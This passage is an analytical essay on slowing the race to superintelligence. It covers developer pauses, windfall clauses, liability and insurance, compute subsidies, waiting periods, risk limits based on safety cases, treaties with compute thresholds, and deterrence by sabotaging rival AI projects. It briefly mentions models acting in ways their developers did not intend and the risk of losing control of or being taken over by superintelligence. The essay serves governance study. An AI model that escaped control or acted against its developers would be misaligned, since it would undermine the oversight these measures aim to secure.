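OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work without any agreement, and Anthropic's November delay went beyond what its policy required. The strict version of the theory, that no developer ever slows down unless its rivals do, is therefore wrong. The theory works better as a prediction of how long developers will delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, but Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days at first. He would accept about four to six times as much delay if his rivals had to accept it too. Some of the difference may reflect caution about an untested method, since he calls the 14 days an experiment.

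Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies even to small improvements. These delays are several times those from Anthropic's wait, but Lifland and his colleagues still think the longer wait is too short.

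Incidents explain much of the rest. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer slowdown all came after models had done something their developers had not intended. An incident gives a company selfish reasons to stop, since another could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers. These cases show that companies respond to visible failures in their own systems, but they are weaker evidence that a company would slow down over a danger that had not yet caused trouble, which is the kind that matters most with superintelligence.

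The November delay is more impressive, because Amodei says no incident caused it. But Anthropic was under public pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The timing also suited the company's political aims. Amodei published his essay shortly before a new Congress, and Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power there was about to shift.

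The delay may also have slowed capability research less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose such a trick. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position can use the chips freed by a training pause to serve customers. Neither case proves that safety was a pretext. Records of how each company used its chips before and during a pause would show how much capability research it gave up.

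Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering 11 days earlier. Investors may have seen safety as good for business, or they may have thought the delay was too small to matter. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption could also have moved the price. One day's trading is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

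Outside evaluation offers better evidence that good practices spread. In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI, but so may the White House Accord, which called for similar steps between the two announcements. Admitting evaluators also slows a company much less than pausing does, so the spread of this practice does not show that rivals would copy a substantial delay.

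There is no clear evidence that either company's pauses caused the other's. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for about three and a half weeks in all, and Anthropic announced its longer delay two months later. That could be the start of the reciprocity Fudenberg and Koh describe, but neither company gave the other's restraint as its reason.

Anthropic has not yet made its new measures permanent. On 2 December 2026, its website still listed the July version of its policy as current, although Amodei hopes to formalise the measures over time. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). At about the same time, it will have to decide whether its next model is safe and secure enough to begin pretraining. If it decides the model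 is not, and a rival has just released a better one, delaying again would be stronger evidence of unilateral restraint than anything either company did in 2026.

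## Ways of weakening the incentive to rush

Amodei would accept a much longer wait between models if a law imposed it on his rivals too. Such a law would limit speed directly. Governments and companies could also weaken the incentive to rush by reducing the reward for being first, making developers pay for more of the harm they cause, lowering the safety tax, or helping rivals check on each other.

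### Shrinking the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the basic race model, in which the enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing, and showed that it could also make a race safer.

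Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and a donated dollar is worth *q* dollars to every developer, whoever donates it. The clause then reduces enmity from *e* to

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ + *q*τ).

For two developers that know each other's capabilities, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 23% without the clause. It falls to 13% if they pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents. If they pledge all of it, the risk is zero, because neither cares which of them wins.

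Both developers gain from signing if a donated dollar is worth more than 58 cents to them, because each expects a payoff of 0.58 without the clause and *q* if they both pledge everything. In a more dangerous race, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each expects only 0.17 without the clause, so a donated dollar only has to be worth more than 17 cents. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a developer risks nothing by signing first.

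A leader can also gain by signing the pledge late. Suppose its lead is so narrow that it would choose a safety of 0.4 without the pledge. If everyone pledges 68% of the prize and a donated dollar is worth 70 cents to it, the leader can choose complete safety and still win, which doubles its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.8. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway only loses money by signing.

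The clause works best when the prize is money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep its profits. The winner's donations would also do little to reassure a government that fears foreign domination. The risk falls to zero only if developers want nothing besides money from winning, such as fame or influence.

A joint project weakens the incentive to rush even more, since partners who own the result together have no reason to race each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a public-private partnership. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

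A consortium without China would end the race among the partners but not the race with China, and it might make that one worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not sit idle while the United States built superintelligence in a huge desert facility that satellites could easily see. A consortium that included China would avoid this problem, but Hendrycks and his coauthors say policymakers have shown less interest in one.

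Putting all the work in one place also makes one organisation's mistakes matter more. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government-run project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

### Making developers pay for harm

The break-even rule for racing assumes a catastrophe has a payoff of 0 for the developer. Liability law could in principle make that payoff very negative, but a company cannot lose more than it owns.

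Mandatory insurance can partly fix this. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. Under liability alone, it can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected cost is $200 million a year. If it has to insure against the full $200 billion, a fair premium is $2 billion a year. A precaution that halves the risk then saves the company $1 billion a year instead of $100 million.

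Insurance encourages a precaution only if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium. Otherwise insurance makes companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways to prevent this, including monitoring customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. It recommends making insurance mandatory only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Under this mandate, a developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because it would be paying premiums to itself. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

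Insurance raises the limit on how much can be paid in damages but does not remove it. An insurer with $500 billion of capital loses no more in a $100 trillion disaster than in a $500 billion one, so its premiums will not reflect the difference. A government could promise to pay the rest, but developers would then have even less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation. He says that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would use liability to enforce companies' other duties, and objects that the framework states liability only as a single principle, without a workable standard.

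### Making safety cheaper

If safety work costs less, a developer gives up less speed by doing it. One way to lower the cost is to subsidise computing power, but that also lowers the cost of capability research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. If a developer uses *X* units for safety and *Y* for performance, its performance *P* and its odds of avoiding a disaster *S* are

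*P* = *BY*^β and *S* = *AX*^α*P*^(−θ).

Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If a developer buys *c* times as much computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before, *S* is multiplied by *c*^(α − θβ). More computing power therefore makes the developer less safe when θ is above α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1, and the developer starts with a 20% risk. If it quadruples its computing power, the risk rises to 26% when θ is 1.5 but falls to 15% when θ is 0.5.

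Developers may also change how they divide their computing power when its price falls. Jensen and colleagues find that this does not change the cutoff for identical competitors. They solved the model for many sets of values, so the result is a strong pattern, not a proof. Nobody knows θ for superintelligence. If aligning AI becomes much harder once it surpasses people, θ could be high, in which case cheap chips would make a race more dangerous.

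Subsidising only one developer can help if the subsidy is large enough. As that developer's computing power becomes almost free, its rivals can no longer compete. It can then spend heavily on safety and still win, so the risk of disaster approaches zero. But this assumes that developers value performance only as a means of winning. A developer that also wanted powerful AI sooner would spend some of the subsidy on getting it.

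Smaller subsidies are less reliable, even when they go to the more careful developer. If its rival cuts corners to keep up, the careful developer may be unable to make up for the lost safety. Under many assumptions, it is safer to subsidise the developer that fears disaster less. The subsidy relieves the pressure on that developer, and the more fearful one will not sacrifice as much safety to compete. A government would have to know a lot about both developers to choose correctly.

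Directly funding safety research avoids much of this problem, although in Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by racing somewhat faster. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Han and colleagues on rewarding safe development and taxing unsafe development. Rewards and taxes can both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only taxes can hold back innovation too much.

### Limiting speed directly

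In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described four ways for the American government to slow frontier AI:

1. Pause improvements in capability, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Require them to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capability research.
3. Let them use a model for AI research only once it is about nine months old.
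4. Limit the risk of an existential catastrophe that each company may run per month.

The first is a stopgap while the government prepares one of the others. In the second, companies publish the research, so auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that secretly used the 25% for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods secret by leaving them out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the research proved useful.

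The fourth option relies on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines these as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would judge each company's safety case and estimate the company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require any company whose average exceeded the limit to reduce its risk.

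In the AI Futures Project's example, which Gan borrowed for his race model, this regime cuts the risk of a full-speed, 18-month takeoff from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran an average risk of about 1% a month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company's limit would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk at 40%.

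Even 1% a month is a very lenient limit. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The proposed limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the disaster in question could kill everyone.

Unlike a fixed share of computing power, a risk limit slows companies most when their systems are most dangerous, and it rewards them for using safer designs or withdrawing a misaligned model. But it depends on risk estimates that nobody knows how to make well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The limit might also encourage companies to reduce next month's risk at the expense of long-term alignment research.

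In August, the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal regime. By December, Lifland and his colleagues favoured a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and had published a post arguing that safety cases were not the right way to pace AI for now. A cap is cruder, but an auditor can check it more easily.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is similar to the third option. It would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to stop AI from building its successors without human intervention or understanding.

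*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a rule would delay superintelligence. The waits add up over several generations of AI, but companies can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A delay of about four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing. Companies might also split a large improvement into several that are each too small to count as significant, to avoid the waits.

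Waiting periods slow progress more when AI contributes more to AI research. Someone who doubts that self-improvement will be fast would therefore expect little delay, and has less reason to oppose waiting periods.

### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to develop their products more slowly looks much like a cartel. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that such bidding would endanger public safety.

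Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. AI companies that agreed to slow down together could likewise agree to spend less on safety.

A law that sets the limit removes most of the difficulty, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. They can also lobby together for such a law. Without a law, each company can adopt a limit independently, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, or Congress could exempt specific safety agreements. An exemption would have to be narrow, and outsiders would need to see what the companies had agreed to.

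The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already, with little preparation, require AI companies to slow down, though some measures may need approval from Congress. But a commenter on its blog argued that no existing law clearly allows this. The Defense Production Act, for example, is meant to increase factory output, so it doesn't clearly cover restricting data centres. The commenter added that writing an ordinary regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can ask a judge to block it. That could be too late if AI can replace the best AI researchers in 2027.

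### Whether domestic limits help China win

The main political objection to a domestic limit is that China would keep going. How quickly it would catch up depends on how much of its progress comes from copying. Suppose China is seven months behind and the United States halves its speed. If Chinese developers work independently, they catch up in 14 months. If half of their progress comes from American models and ideas, and that half slows in proportion, they advance at three quarters of their old speed and take 28 months to catch up.

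The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. While moving more slowly, the United States could also protect its models from theft, and might then have a larger lead at the most dangerous stage than if it had raced. China might adopt similar limits because it wants safe AI too.

This is a good answer to the claim that any limit means defeat, but it supports only a short delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic pacing could gain at most a year or so.

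### Letting rivals check on each other

In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, fast and reliable news of a rival's restraint can make it easier for a firm to stop. Evaluators who work inside the companies could provide such news by interviewing staff, testing unreleased models and checking how much computing power goes to research. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit such evaluators.

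The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, would be enough within the United States. They would be less reliable between countries, because a government can tamper with hardware or hide a whole data centre. Inspectors might need devices that monitor the connections between chips, or chips modified to run existing models but not train new ones. Both need more development before rival powers could rely on them.

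Training advanced AI is easier to monitor than most kinds of research because it needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. But inspections could reveal trade secrets or military work. Equipment that reports only whether a data centre is following the rules may solve this problem, though each side would have to trust that the other had not built a secret way around it.

### Treaties

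In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would make all AI research public during their joint delay, so that cheating would be easier to notice and a company would gain less from a discovery.

One danger of a long pause is that unused chips pile up. If the agreement collapsed, both sides could use them all at once and advance extremely quickly. To address this, Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

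In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

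The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

The treaty's upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

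Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cheater would therefore need a much larger cluster, which would be harder to hide. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory.

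Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the computing power needed would be 81 times lower, and the 16 chips could do in about three weeks what had taken them five years. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

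### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also discourage each other from racing by threatening to sabotage any dangerous project. If a rival would disable a project 80% of the time before it finished, a prize worth 100 would have an expected value of only 20. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, and expect it to arise by default because data centres are easy to attack.

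*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. A developer could try to hide its data centre deep underground, but construction might take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat of attack alone might persuade countries to avoid provocative projects.

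Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, but each side must know what will provoke an attack. A nuclear missile launch is a clear event, whereas AI can become dangerous through many small improvements, so a state might attack too early or discover a dangerous project too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on an escalation ladder in advance, put data centres far from cities and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These steps would make deterrence safer, but they require some of the cooperation that deterrence is supposed to replace.

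### Whether anyone could enforce a limit

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AI. If superintelligence brings dominance, each can gain enormously by cheating while the other complies. Their armed forces also want some of the capabilities the treaty would restrict, such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore considers a voluntary moratorium implausible and a treaty without verification "toothless". Even with verification, no court can punish a nuclear power, and an attack on its data centres could start a war.

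Cheating may also become easier as algorithms improve. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. A project that needs 24 months then has an 8% chance of staying hidden until it finishes. If better algorithms cut that to six months, the chance rises to 53%. Discovery could come too late, and a country that expects this has reason to start its own secret project.

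Supporters of a treaty can answer that enforcement need not be perfect. Each side needs only enough warning to respond before the other finishes, and large projects require scarce chips, a lot of electricity and skilled people. A cheater would risk sanctions, sabotage and a renewed race. It would also risk losing control of its own superintelligence. If both governments take that danger seriously, they are closer to an assurance game, in which good evidence of the other's restraint can be enough to keep each side from racing, even without a large penalty.

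This answer is convincing only while dangerous projects remain large and slow, and only for governments that fear loss of control. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work if countries adopted it soon, but admit that changes in technology could weaken it. They also accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, so they would begin with transparency and build up to a halt. This first step would require little of either country and would test whether they can trust each other's inspections, but chips would spread and algorithms improve in the meantime.

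### What each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The money a developer gains by winning | Power, prestige and fear of a foreign rival |
| Joint project | Rivalry among the partners | Rivalry with outsiders and the project's own mistakes |
| Liability | The developer's loss after an accident | Harm beyond what the company can pay |
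| Mandatory insurance | The cost of risk before an accident | Harm beyond what the insurer can pay, including extinction |
| Cheaper computing power | The cost of both safety and capability research | The reason to spend the savings on speed |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | The computing power left for capability research | Better algorithms and foreign developers |
| Waiting period | How soon a new model can help build the next | Research with older models |
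| Risk limit based on safety cases | The reward for making development safer | Uncertainty about the true risk |
| Embedded evaluators | What outsiders know about a company | The prize, and secret work elsewhere |
| Treaty with verification | How fast every member can go, and the chance of catching cheats | The gain from successful cheating |
| Threat of sabotage | The chance that a racing state finishes its project | The desire to win, and the danger of war |
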